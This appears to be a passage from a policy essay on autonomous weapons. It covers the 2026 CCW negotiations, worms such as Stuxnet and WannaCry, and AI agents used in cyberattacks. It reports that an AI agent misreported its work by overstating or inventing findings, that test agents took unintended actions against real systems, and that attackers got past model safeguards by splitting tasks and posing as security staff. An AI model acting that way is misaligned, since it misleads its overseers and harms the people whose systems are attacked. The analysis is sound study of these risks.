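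This position has some force. Using a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians in a particular town is already illegal there, and a government willing to ignore that rule might ignore a new one. But the existing rules do not specify how long a munition may search or when a person must be able to recall it. The September debate showed that governments have answered these questions very differently. Austria's delegate wanted binding rules partly to avoid "a myriad of national approaches", and Sri Lanka's argued that existing law was not designed for algorithmic warfare.

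Stop Killer Robots (2026) argued in a March statement to the GGE that people can bear meaningful responsibility for a weapon only if they have meaningful control over it. Panama defended human control in the text with a similar argument, that courts need to establish who is responsible if an attack turns out to be a war crime. A commander who launches a weapon without knowing its error rate could otherwise blame the manufacturer, and the manufacturer could blame the commander for using it in the wrong place.

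A treaty that repeated the September wording would make the measures legally binding but set no maximum duration or area. The ICRC's additions would change what armies may do, so the case for making them law is stronger than the case for making the current set of elements law.

Support for negotiations grew quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots counted more than 70, including 66 of the CCW's 128 parties. More than 100 states called for new law at the November conference, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays *The Guardian*.

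The UN's wider membership went further. In Resolution 80/57, from the session that opened in September 2025, the General Assembly called on CCW parties to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 of the UN's 193 members backed a resolution in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee. The ICRC describes that resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). But such resolutions cannot override the CCW's consensus rule.

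### The decision of 21 November 2026

Before the Review Conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol in 25 days of meetings during 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The GGE had met for 10 days a year. The United States suggested a five-year period instead. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected that, noting that governments can agree on a treaty in 15 months.

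Press reports are inconsistent about some European governments' positions on binding law. Antena 3 lists Britain, France and Germany among the opponents, but the same article describes European and NATO countries as supporting a new protocol or being willing to accept one. In its September statement, Britain did not take a side on a treaty and asked for a mandate that builds on the GGE's results and "can command broad support". China supported the continuous development of rules and a "mutually acceptable" mandate in its statement, but did not call for a treaty either.

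The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over its agenda. Russia objected to observers taking part, including the European Union and civil society groups, so the delegations first had to meet informally, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Diplomats told *The Guardian* that Russia deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegation sought a statement everyone could accept.

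The talks ended shortly before 5 am on Saturday, 21 November. Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The GGE has two years to do this. It may also recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

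This goes further than the 2023 mandate, which asked the group only to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one, and Stop Killer Robots called the outcome watered down.

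The choice of verb probably matters less than the consensus rule. If the parties had agreed to negotiate, Russia could still have blocked the resulting protocol. Under the new mandate, the GGE could draft a complete treaty, but any party can block it or insist that it remain voluntary.

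## How a cyber weapon attacks without its operator

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next without anyone having to open a file. An army can't draw a worm's search area on a map, and people don't have to keep it fuelled, so the assumptions behind the CCW text's measures and the supply argument don't hold for it. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who has written a book on autonomous weapons, says in Undark's *Forget Killer Robots* that cyber systems "have been autonomous since the first computer worm copied itself". Worms do spread autonomously, but a worm is an autonomous weapon in the full sense only if it also selects targets and damages them, as some have.

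### From release to end

A self-spreading attack starts when somebody releases the first copy, for example on a USB key or inside a software update. The attack may need no further human action. The copy looks for other machines with a flaw it can use and copies itself to them, and each new copy does the same. Some worms compare each machine they reach with a stored description, which works like a drone's target profile. The worm moves on without damaging machines that don't match, but on those that do, it may erase or encrypt files, or change how machinery runs. The attack ends when the program reaches a stop date, when owners remove it and repair the flaw, or when it runs out of vulnerable machines.

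The damage can be hard to see. The Hacker News (2026) reports that researchers at the security company SentinelOne discovered fast16, a sabotage program from 2005 that falsified the results of high-precision calculation software. It spread by itself so that computers across a whole facility would give the same wrong answers, and an engineer who repeated a calculation on a colleague's computer would have found nothing wrong.

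### Energy and transport from the victims

A worm runs on the electricity of the computers it infects and spreads over their owners' networks. The Slammer worm of January 2003, which fitted into a single 404-byte message, infected at least 75,000 machines. If each drew 200 watts, together they used 15 megawatts, about as much as 40,000 of the hovering quadcopters in the earlier example, and whoever released the worm supplied none of it.

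| What the weapon needs | Attack drone | Worm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy | A crew charges the battery | The victims' power supply |
| Transport | A truck, then the drone's own flight | The victims' networks, or USB keys that people carry |
| The next weapon | A factory builds it | The worm copies itself |
| Design | Engineers, before launch | Programmers, before release |

Only the last row still needs the attacker's own people. The US National Academies' *Technology, Policy, Law, and Ethics of U.S. Cyberattack Capabilities* likewise finds that most of the cost of a cyber weapon is in research and development, while most of the cost of a physical one is in buying it. A worm can make a hundred thousand copies of itself at no extra cost to its author, while the hundredth drone still costs nearly as much as the first.

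This reverses the supply argument, because the victims provide the energy and transport. Once they know about the worm, they can unplug an infected machine or block the worm's traffic, but the attacker cannot cut off supplies that the victims provide. A worm can also keep a campaign going for weeks without its owner's people, which no known autonomous physical weapon can do. It needs only a steady supply of unpatched machines. After the Code Red worm of July 2001, most owners took sixteen days to fix the flaw it used, and thousands had not done so after six weeks.

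### The growth model

The number of infected machines grows roughly like the number of people with an infectious disease. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, describe this growth with a standard model from epidemiology:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N)

Here *I* is the number of infected machines at time *t*, and dI/dt is how fast that number is growing. *N* is the number of machines with the flaw, infected or not. The contact rate *β* is the average number of such machines that each infected machine reaches per second. The term in brackets is the share of vulnerable machines still uninfected. It is close to 1 at first, so the number of infected machines doubles about every ln 2 / *β* seconds. The share falls towards 0 as more contacts reach machines that already have the worm.

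A worm that picks internet addresses at random spreads at a rate *β* = *rN* / 2³², where *r* is the number of addresses each copy tries per second, *N* is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2³² is the number of possible addresses, about 4.3 billion. If owners repair half the vulnerable machines in advance, *β* halves and the number of infected machines takes twice as long to double.

Slammer appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. It used a flaw in Microsoft's database software for which a patch had been available since July 2002. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, plus or minus one second, during the first minute. That makes *β* about 0.082 per second, so each infected machine reached another vulnerable one roughly every 12 seconds. The formula for random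 addresses gives a similar doubling time of 10 seconds, based on 75,000 vulnerable machines and an average of about 4,000 addresses tried per second by each copy.

Starting from one machine, it takes about 16 doublings to reach 75,000, or 2.3 minutes if growth never slows. The model, which allows for the shrinking number of uninfected machines, gives lower figures:

| Time since release | If growth never slowed | Model with 75,000 vulnerable machines |
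| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 133 | 133 |
| 2 minutes | 17,800 | 14,400 |
| 2.3 minutes | 75,000 | 37,500 |
| 3 minutes | 2.4 million | 72,700 |

In the model, Slammer reaches 90% of the vulnerable machines after about 2.7 minutes, but the measurements show only that it passed 90% within 10 minutes. Flaws in the worm kept the researchers from counting infected machines directly at the start, so they inferred its early growth from the traffic it sent. The data fit the model very well until about three minutes after release, when all the copies together were trying 55 million addresses a second. Growth then slowed because the worm had clogged the networks it travelled on. Paxson (2017), in the lecture slides *Malware*, explains the slowdown as a fall in *β*.

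The clogging also caused the harm. Slammer had no instructions to damage anything, yet airlines cancelled flights, cash machines failed, and emergency call-takers in Bellevue, near Seattle, lost their data-entry terminals. The National Academies note that the indirect effects of a cyberattack are usually more important than the direct ones, while the reverse is usually true of a physical attack. This makes it harder to anticipate and limit a cyber weapon's effects, which the CCW text requires for LAWS. A planner can estimate how many buildings stand near a radar, but Slammer's author had no obvious way of knowing that exploiting a flaw in database software would disrupt an emergency call centre.

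Chance adds to the uncertainty, because a worm that happens to find a few vulnerable machines in the first minutes gains a lead that keeps growing. In 100 simulations, a worm like Code Red infected an average of 55% of vulnerable machines in four hours, but planning for 95% of the outcomes meant allowing for up to 80% of them to be infected.

### Too fast for people

Every delay in responding multiplies the number of infected machines:

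growth during the delay = 2^(delay / doubling time)

Slammer would have grown 3.7-fold in the 16 seconds that the supervisor in the earlier missile example needed, and 133-fold in a minute. Code Red doubled about every 37 minutes, so an administrator who needed an hour would have faced about three times as many infected machines as at the start.

Administrators responded quickly to Slammer. Within an hour, many sites were blocking its traffic, which was easy to recognise and could be blocked with little disruption. But Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, found that the blocking relieved the networks without limiting the spread, because the worm had already reached almost every vulnerable machine. They concluded that defences against fast worms have to be automatic.

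People have a better chance against a slower worm. *Internet Quarantine*, a paper from the Californian internet research centre CAIDA, considers one that tries 10 addresses a second. To keep it from infecting more than 10% of vulnerable machines in a day, defenders have less than 25 minutes to react if they block each infected machine by its address, but almost three hours if they block every message that contains the worm's code. The blocking also has to cover nearly all paths through the internet.

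The need for speed therefore removes people from the defence as well as the attack. Vignard noted in 2017 that some automated responses to network threats already ran without people observing or controlling them in real time. She also cited an allegation by Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor, that an American programme called MonsterMind could one day strike back automatically at the source of an attack. Blocking a message by mistake is usually easy to undo, but striking back is much riskier. The machines that send a worm's traffic belong to its victims, so an automatic counterattack could hit a hospital that the worm had infected a minute earlier.

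### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a worm that became public in 2010, sabotaged the centrifuges that enrich uranium at Natanz in Iran. Undark attributes it to American and Israeli experts, though neither government has officially admitted a role. The plant's control computers were probably not connected to the internet, so the attackers could not count on sending commands during the attack. *Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues of an early version, concludes that the designers made the worm autonomous for this reason. It could download updates and pass them from machine to machine, but its operators had no fine control over it.

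The designers compensated with a strict check for the target. People had chosen the plant, and the early version checked for it by comparing the valves and sensors it found with a stored description that matches what is publicly known of Natanz. It then waited for the plant to reach normal running, which could take about a month, before interfering. The software itself chose which centrifuges to attack by rating up to 18 groups and picking the six with the highest ratings. During the attack, it showed the plant's staff false readings.

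As far as the public record shows, the check worked, and Stuxnet sabotaged no other plant. A drone's classifier that wrongly accepted 2% of objects would have picked 2,000 wrong targets among 100,000 machines. A cyber weapon can do much better because it reads the names and settings of equipment exactly, while a drone's classifier has to work from a blurred shape on camera. It is less certain that Stuxnet did damage at Natanz. Iran Times reports that international inspectors found in late 2009 that the plant had stopped using 1,000 centrifuges, which makes sabotage probable but does not prove it.

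The worm spread well beyond its target. By 29 September 2010 it had infected about 100,000 computers, roughly 40% of them outside Iran, according to the security company Symantec, which saw traffic from more than 155 countries. Symantec traced a sample of 12,000 infections to just ten initial ones, at five organisations with a presence in Iran. It called the infections beyond the target "collateral damage", and thought the attackers may have accepted them in order to reach computers that were not online. For most owners the harm was the work of finding and removing the worm, which is milder than the harm from an explosion but affected tens of thousands of uninvolved people's computers.

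Stuxnet's copies on USB keys deleted themselves after infecting three computers, but this cap did little to limit the total number of infections. If each infected computer passes the worm to one new key, and each key infects three computers, new infections triple every round, and the tenth round alone produces 59,049. To make an outbreak die out, a cap would have to hold each machine to fewer than one new infection on average. Stuxnet also spread over local networks, where the USB limit did not apply.

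The end dates limited how long each version could spread, but not how far it could spread in that time. The early version was set to stop infecting computers on 4 July 2009, and the later ones on 24 June 2012. The attackers had compiled a new version by 22 June 2009, twelve days before the first date, so the campaign continued after the early version expired. The early version also stopped contacting its command servers on 11 January 2009, almost six months before it was set to stop spreading. During those months it could no longer fetch new instructions from them, although somebody could still have introduced an update by hand.

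The attackers also could not easily predict how far a copy would travel. The March and April 2010 versions were almost identical, yet the March version accounted for 69% of the infections Symantec traced. Symantec suggests that the attackers may have released the March version in a department with weaker security, though Symantec's sample may also be misleading.

### NotPetya

The attackers behind NotPetya released it where most of the first victims would be Ukrainian, and may have been trying to choose their victims this way. On 27 June 2017 they distributed it through an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian businesses use to file their taxes. It spread from each infected computer through the local network and made the disks unreadable. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not recover their files. The American and British governments blamed the Russian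 military, and Russia denied responsibility.

Releasing NotPetya through Ukrainian tax software was the nearest equivalent to drawing a drone's search area around Ukraine, but it did not contain the worm because company networks cross borders. Foreign companies with offices in Ukraine also had the software, and the worm spread from those offices to the rest of their systems. It disabled computers at the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and FedEx's European subsidiary TNT Express, and reached Rosneft, the Russian state oil company. A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion, according to Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser at the time.

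Maersk alone lost $250 million to $300 million and had to reinstall about 45,000 computers. It could rebuild its network quickly partly because one copy of an essential directory survived in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the server offline before the worm arrived.

It is unclear whether NotPetya's developers lost control of it or did not care where it went. Published analyses describe no check that would have confined the damage to Ukraine. Some criminal programs check a computer's keyboard language and spare certain countries. NotPetya's developers apparently did not try this, though it would have been imprecise because Ukrainian speakers live elsewhere and foreigners work in Kyiv.

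### WannaCry

WannaCry had struck six weeks earlier, on 12 May 2017. It encrypted files and demanded a ransom, and within days it had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In Britain, some hospitals lost access to their computers and had to turn patients away or divert ambulances. The British health department later estimated the cost to the National Health Service at £92 million. Estimates of worldwide damage range from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $4 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea, which denied it.

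Each copy of WannaCry first tried to contact a long, meaningless web address, and went on to spread and encrypt files only if nothing answered. Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British security researcher, found the address in the code on the first day and saw that nobody owned it. He registered it for about $11, hoping to track the infections, and only afterwards learned that he had switched the worm off. Copies that could reach the address stopped spreading and encrypting, but files that WannaCry had already encrypted stayed locked.

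Researchers often run malware in an isolated test system that answers every web request, so the developers may have included the address check to make the program shut down there. They probably did not mean it as an off switch. A stranger was able to use it as one, and this was the most effective stop in these cases, because the developers had left the address unregistered and the switch unprotected.

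An attacker who wanted a kill switch that no one else could use would have to make each copy of the worm verify that the command was genuine. Each copy would also need a connection to receive the command. A drone needs one to receive an abort command too, but a worm can be on hundreds of thousands of machines, many of them behind filters that block unfamiliar traffic. Some computers infected with WannaCry could not reach Hutchins's address for this reason. The worm continued when it got no reply, like a drone that carries on when it loses its link. A worm that needed regular permission to continue would fail more safely, but defenders could stop it by blocking the permission, so attackers have a strong reason not to build one.

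### Software limits and physical limits

The limits built into these worms all resemble limits that people set on physical weapons before launch:

| Limit | Physical counterpart | Where it held or failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check for a particular target | Target profile | Held for Stuxnet's sabotage, but did not limit infection |
| End date | Timer or battery | Ended each Stuxnet version, in the last case after two to three years |
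| Cap on spread | Limit on the number of attacks | Held for each USB key that carried Stuxnet, but not for the total |
| Place of release | Search area | Failed for NotPetya, which crossed borders inside company networks |
| Off switch | Abort command | Worked for WannaCry, but in an outsider's hands and after much of the damage |

Slammer had none of these. Like a contact mine, it affected whatever it touched, except that it went looking for its victims.

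A cyber weapon's end date works only if the code is correct and the computer's clock is right, whereas a drone's battery runs down even if its software is faulty. Programmers cannot assume their code is correct. Slammer's author made two mistakes in the few lines that chose random addresses, so many copies could try only part of the internet. This accidental limit was weak because different copies covered different parts.

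Anyone who obtains a copy of a worm can also remove its limits. Within days of Hutchins's discovery, researchers found altered versions of WannaCry that did not check the address. An army that captures a drone with a 20-minute battery can fit a larger battery to that drone alone, whereas someone who edits a worm can release as many copies without the limits as the networks can carry.

Copying also makes each failure more serious. Amended Protocol II allows one scattered mine in a thousand to still work after 120 days. If a worm's end date failed equally often, 100 of 100,000 copies would stay active. Unlike a leftover mine, a single active copy can spread again to every vulnerable machine. A safeguard adequate for mines is therefore much too weak for a program that reproduces. The most reliable protection is to use a weapon that does not spread by itself, so that the attacker has to put it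 on each target.

### Operations that people steer

Human operators directly control many cyber operations. Anderson (2016), in *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems–But Not Cyber-Weapons?*, argued that cyber weapons already existed and were spreading rapidly, while fully autonomous physical weapons were still hypothetical. But a weapon can exist and be dangerous without being autonomous. In the December 2015 attack that cut the power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine, the attackers controlled every step. They spent months inside the electricity companies' networks, then opened the circuit breakers by remote control while staff watched a cursor move across their screens.

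People can also narrow an operation after a broad start. In the SolarWinds espionage campaign, which became public in December 2020, as many as 18,000 organisations installed an update with a hidden entry point, but the intruders went further into only about a hundred companies and a few government agencies. They copied information but destroyed nothing, so this was not an attack in the sense of the other cases. It still shows that an operation can reach many machines without harming them all, provided that a person chooses which ones to pursue. *Responsible Cyber Offense* (Adams, Aitel and colleagues, 2021), written after SolarWinds, assumed that governments would continue such operations and urged them to minimise the harm to societies.

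Tailoring a cyber weapon to its target also limits its use elsewhere. The part of Stuxnet that damaged centrifuges, for example, is useless against a bank. The National Academies note that cyberattacks usually need more intelligence about the target than physical attacks do. Symantec estimated that Stuxnet took five to ten core developers, plus many other people, about six months, and that they would have needed the plant's designs and a replica of its equipment for testing. War on the Rocks argues that people may exaggerate the unintended consequences of cyberattacks, whose effects may be temporary. That argument fits Slammer better than NotPetya, since Slammer's disruption faded as sites blocked its traffic.

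The part of a cyber weapon that breaks into computers is much easier to reuse than the part that does the damage. The US National Security Agency developed and lost a break-in tool called EternalBlue. Unknown people published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft had released a patch, and within three months two other attackers had built it into the worms WannaCry and NotPetya. The agency may have used the tool carefully, with people steering every operation, but the attackers who reused it did not have to do the same.

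Human steering is still the strongest limit in these cases, because the operator can notice an unexpected hospital or factory and leave it alone. It also keeps operations small, since a team that needs days to work through one network can attack only a few networks at a time, unless AI agents take over the work.

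## AI agents in cyber attacks and the computers they need

An AI agent uses an AI model to plan and carry out a series of actions with software tools. Given hacking tools, it can do much of a human intruder's work, and one team can run many agents at once. Unlike a worm, which carries everything it needs, an agent needs continued access to a large model. Whoever controls the computers that run the model may therefore be able to stop the attack.

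### How an agent chooses its next step

The model reads its goal and what it has learned so far, then writes a command. A program runs the command and returns the result, which the model reads before writing the next command. If a stolen password doesn't work, the agent can look for another or try a different machine.

A worm also reacts to what it finds, but only in ways its programmers wrote down. Anyone with Stuxnet's code can work out which equipment it will sabotage, but nobody can work out an agent's path from its code. If the agent had only three options at each of 32 steps, it would have 3³² possible paths, or about 1.9 quadrillion. Testers can measure how often it reaches its goal, but they cannot check everything it might do on the way. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts its own case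 among several that year in which agents under test took actions their operators had not intended, some of them against real systems.

Operators can limit an agent from outside, for example by letting its tools connect only to certain addresses. This works like a drone's search area. The limit holds even if the model doesn't follow instructions, as long as the agent doesn't find a way around it.

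The agent needs a large model, which also restricts where it can run. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that determine its output), stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, about 2.5 billion times the size of the Slammer worm. An ordinary office computer cannot run such a model, so the model usually stays on a server elsewhere and only its commands reach the network under attack.

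*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) defines an autonomous cyber weapon as a system that, within a state's authorisation, selects its own targets from a set and chooses its own actions against them, without a person approving each engagement in real time. A hacking agent falls outside this definition if a person authorises every action against every target. Real operations can be hard to classify because people may approve some steps and not others.

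### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected attackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It called the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers broke into a few of the targets.

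People began each operation by entering a target. Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for flaws and wrote code to exploit them, mostly with the help of freely available tools. A person had to approve the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials to get deeper into the network, and the final choice of what data to take. Anthropic gives typical times for two stages:

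| Stage | Claude's work | The operator's work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find a flaw, write code to exploit it and break in | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Copy a database and sort its contents by value | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

The two stages together took an operator between 7 and 30 minutes per target. An operator who did nothing else could handle 16 to 68 targets in an eight-hour day. The real number would be lower, because operators also had to choose targets and check Claude's results.

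Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but that share is weak evidence of who made the important decisions. Someone who picks a bank and approves the break-in does almost none of the work but decides that the attack will happen. Inside the bank's network, though, Claude chose which systems to pursue, much as the drone at Zaporizhzhia probably chose what to hit at a petrol station that people had picked as the target.

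The approvals may also have been weaker than they sound. The operator reviewed Claude's own write-ups, which often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. For example, Claude claimed to have credentials that did not work. An operator with two minutes and no other source of information would have had little chance of noticing these errors. The staff who approved the Minab target had a similar problem, although a false credential mostly wastes the intruder's time. Anthropic regarded Claude's errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

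The division of labour Anthropic describes is plausible, but the 80 to 90% is best treated as a rough figure. Anthropic inferred it from the volume and timing of requests, which reached several operations per second. It could see only what the group did with Claude, not any planning or hacking that people did with other tools, so it may have underestimated the human share. It named no victims and published no technical traces that outsiders could check. It also had a commercial interest, since it sells AI and the same document recommends AI for cyber defence. On the other hand, a company has little reason to invent a case in which intruders fooled its own model by posing as employees of security firms.

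Like the SolarWinds intruders, GTG-1002 was stealing information, but an intruder who wanted to erase the database would do much of the same work to get in.

### Tests on simulated networks

AISI tests what agents can do when nobody approves any step after the start. Its test network, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company's network of about 20 machines. The agent begins with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. AISI divided the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. The steps include stealing credentials, moving from machine to machine and working out how unfamiliar programs function. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the agent as a standard design with common hacking tools. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes.

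In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first model to finish the range. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version did better in May and also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

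On 1 December AISI published results for a harder range called "Zero Energy". Its network had stronger security controls, and its builders had not planted a route for the agent to find. The agent had no login credentials and had to gain control of the research department's Windows systems. Two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* is the source for the number of runs.

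| Published | Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
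| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The difference between 3 and 6 successes out of 10 could easily be luck. If both versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least that large could still appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. The Zero Energy results are much harder to attribute to luck, because the older model failed every time and the newer ones never did.

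The agents also worked differently on Zero Energy, forming hypotheses about the protected services, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). This way of working is less like a worm's than anything in the April test, where AISI had laid out a route in advance. It also makes an agent's path harder to anticipate, since even the people who built the network didn't know the way in.

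Models still fail many tasks in other tests. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra had a 39% success rate on "hard" challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenges in the highest category.

### What a test range leaves out

The Last Ones had no active defenders, no defensive software, and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy added automated protection on its machines, but still had no security team watching for an intruder. Defenders matter because an attack with many steps gives them many chances to notice it. Suppose each of 32 steps has a probability *p* of setting off an alarm that somebody acts on in time. An agent that could otherwise complete every step then succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)³²:

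| Chance of being stopped at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 72% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 3% |

Even modest defences therefore greatly reduce the chance that a single attack succeeds, but they help less against an attacker who can try many networks. At 5% per step, an attacker who sent agents into 30 networks would still expect to succeed in about six.

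Zero Energy was also easier than its builders intended. A configuration error let the agents reach protected internal services from the start. One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest patches. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services, though most organisations now depend on the cloud. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse, so the public versions might have refused the task.

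AISI nevertheless calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better tools, a larger budget or a human helper could all improve an agent's performance. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, cautioned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. The two positions are compatible because AISI was describing the models' abilities, while Haigh was talking about attacks on organisations that actively defend themselves.

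### Agents in real intrusions

Real attacks since the summer of 2026 give some evidence about defended networks. Many intruders have used ARTEX, a free program that connects an AI model to hacking tools and has no model of its own. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that some of these intrusions went from the choice of a target to privileged access in under three hours.

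Most attempts seem to fail. The security company CrowdStrike found that one Chinese espionage group had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine, a known success rate of under 5%, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. But The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* cites CrowdStrike for about 140 targets breached by the same group in 11 days, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure. In a separate campaign through a backup service, intruders tried to enter the systems of more than 2,250 customers, and investigators found that at least 162, or about 7%, had been compromised.

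A low success rate matters less when attempts are cheap. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC found recent attacks of this kind used familiar weaknesses and gave intruders no new abilities, but were faster, more persistent and cheaper. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* explains that ARTEX is noisy enough to trigger alarms, but defenders may not have time to respond. For example, a three-hour attack that triggers an alarm at midnight would be over before a security team arrives at eight.

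### Energy and computing

Suppose an agent's model runs on a server that draws 10 kilowatts for 20 hours. The server uses 200 kilowatt-hours, about 1,560 times the energy in the battery of the quadcopter described earlier. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, this costs $40. Energy still limits the attack far less than it limits the quadcopter, because the server takes its power from the grid instead of having to carry a battery.

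The price of using a model barely limits a single attack. The median run on Zero Energy took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and 73 million tokens, and cost $168. At that price, a million dollars would pay for almost 6,000 runs. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429, so the newer model cut both the time and the cost by more than half.

Computing does limit how many attacks can run at once:

attacks per day = servers × agents per server × 24 / hours per attack

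An attacker with 100 servers, each running one agent that takes 20 hours per attack, can complete 120 attacks a day and needs a megawatt of power. If each server could run ten agents at the same speed, the attacker could complete 1,200 a day. The computing needed grows in proportion to the number of attacks. The Slammer worm had no such limit, because every machine it infected helped it spread. Computing therefore limits a campaign of agents roughly as trucks and warheads limit a campaign of drones, although a government or large company may already own thousands of suitable servers.

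### Cutting off the model

An agent cannot choose its next command without the model. A supplier who refuses to deliver drones affects only later missions, but a company that hosts the model can interrupt an attack in progress. Its power depends on where the model runs:

| Where the model runs | Who can cut it off | What makes this difficult |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The provider's servers, through the attacker's account | The provider | It has to notice the misuse, and the attacker may have other accounts |
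| The provider's servers, through a stolen access key | The provider or the key's owner | The use looks like a paying customer's |
| Rented servers with a copy of the model | The hosting company | It may not see what the model is doing |
| Servers that the attacker has broken into | Their owners | They have to discover the intrusion |
| The attacker's own servers | The attacker, or someone who can seize or disconnect them | The attacker may be a government |

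A provider can also make its model refuse forbidden requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and repeated ones can attract attention. OpenAI more closely monitors accounts it considers risky and applies stricter limits to them.

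Detection was slow in the GTG-1002 case. Anthropic banned accounts over ten days as it identified them, while the attack stages in its examples took hours. The intruders had also begun by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Banning an account doesn't undo what an agent has already done. Claude had created a hidden user account in one database, and Anthropic found evidence that the group passed its access on to other teams.

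Attackers can also use computing that other people pay for. Amazon's security researchers observed a campaign in which ARTEX agents stole access keys for AI models and used the computing those keys provided to find more keys, according to The Vanguard USA. Like a worm, such a campaign runs on its victims' resources, but it is easier to stop because the providers can cancel the keys.

Removing the agent software is less effective than cutting off the model. ARTEX's developer took it offline on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version remained in circulation. Researchers found more than 1,600 exposed control consoles in early November. If a model provider closes an intruder's account, the intruder can connect the same program to a different model. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on the attackers' installations that the FBI analysed. The FBI attributed this to the models'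 abilities, low cost and apparent lack of safeguards. If the attackers paid a company for access to these models, the company could cut them off, but it could not do so if the attackers ran their own copies.

Cutting off access is also a poor way for AI providers to restrain armed forces. Anthropic could not shut down the copies of Claude that the Pentagon had already installed, and a government that uses its own servers can exclude outside companies from the decision to shut an agent down. Stopping the agent then depends on the commanders who run it.

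### How far open-weight models lag

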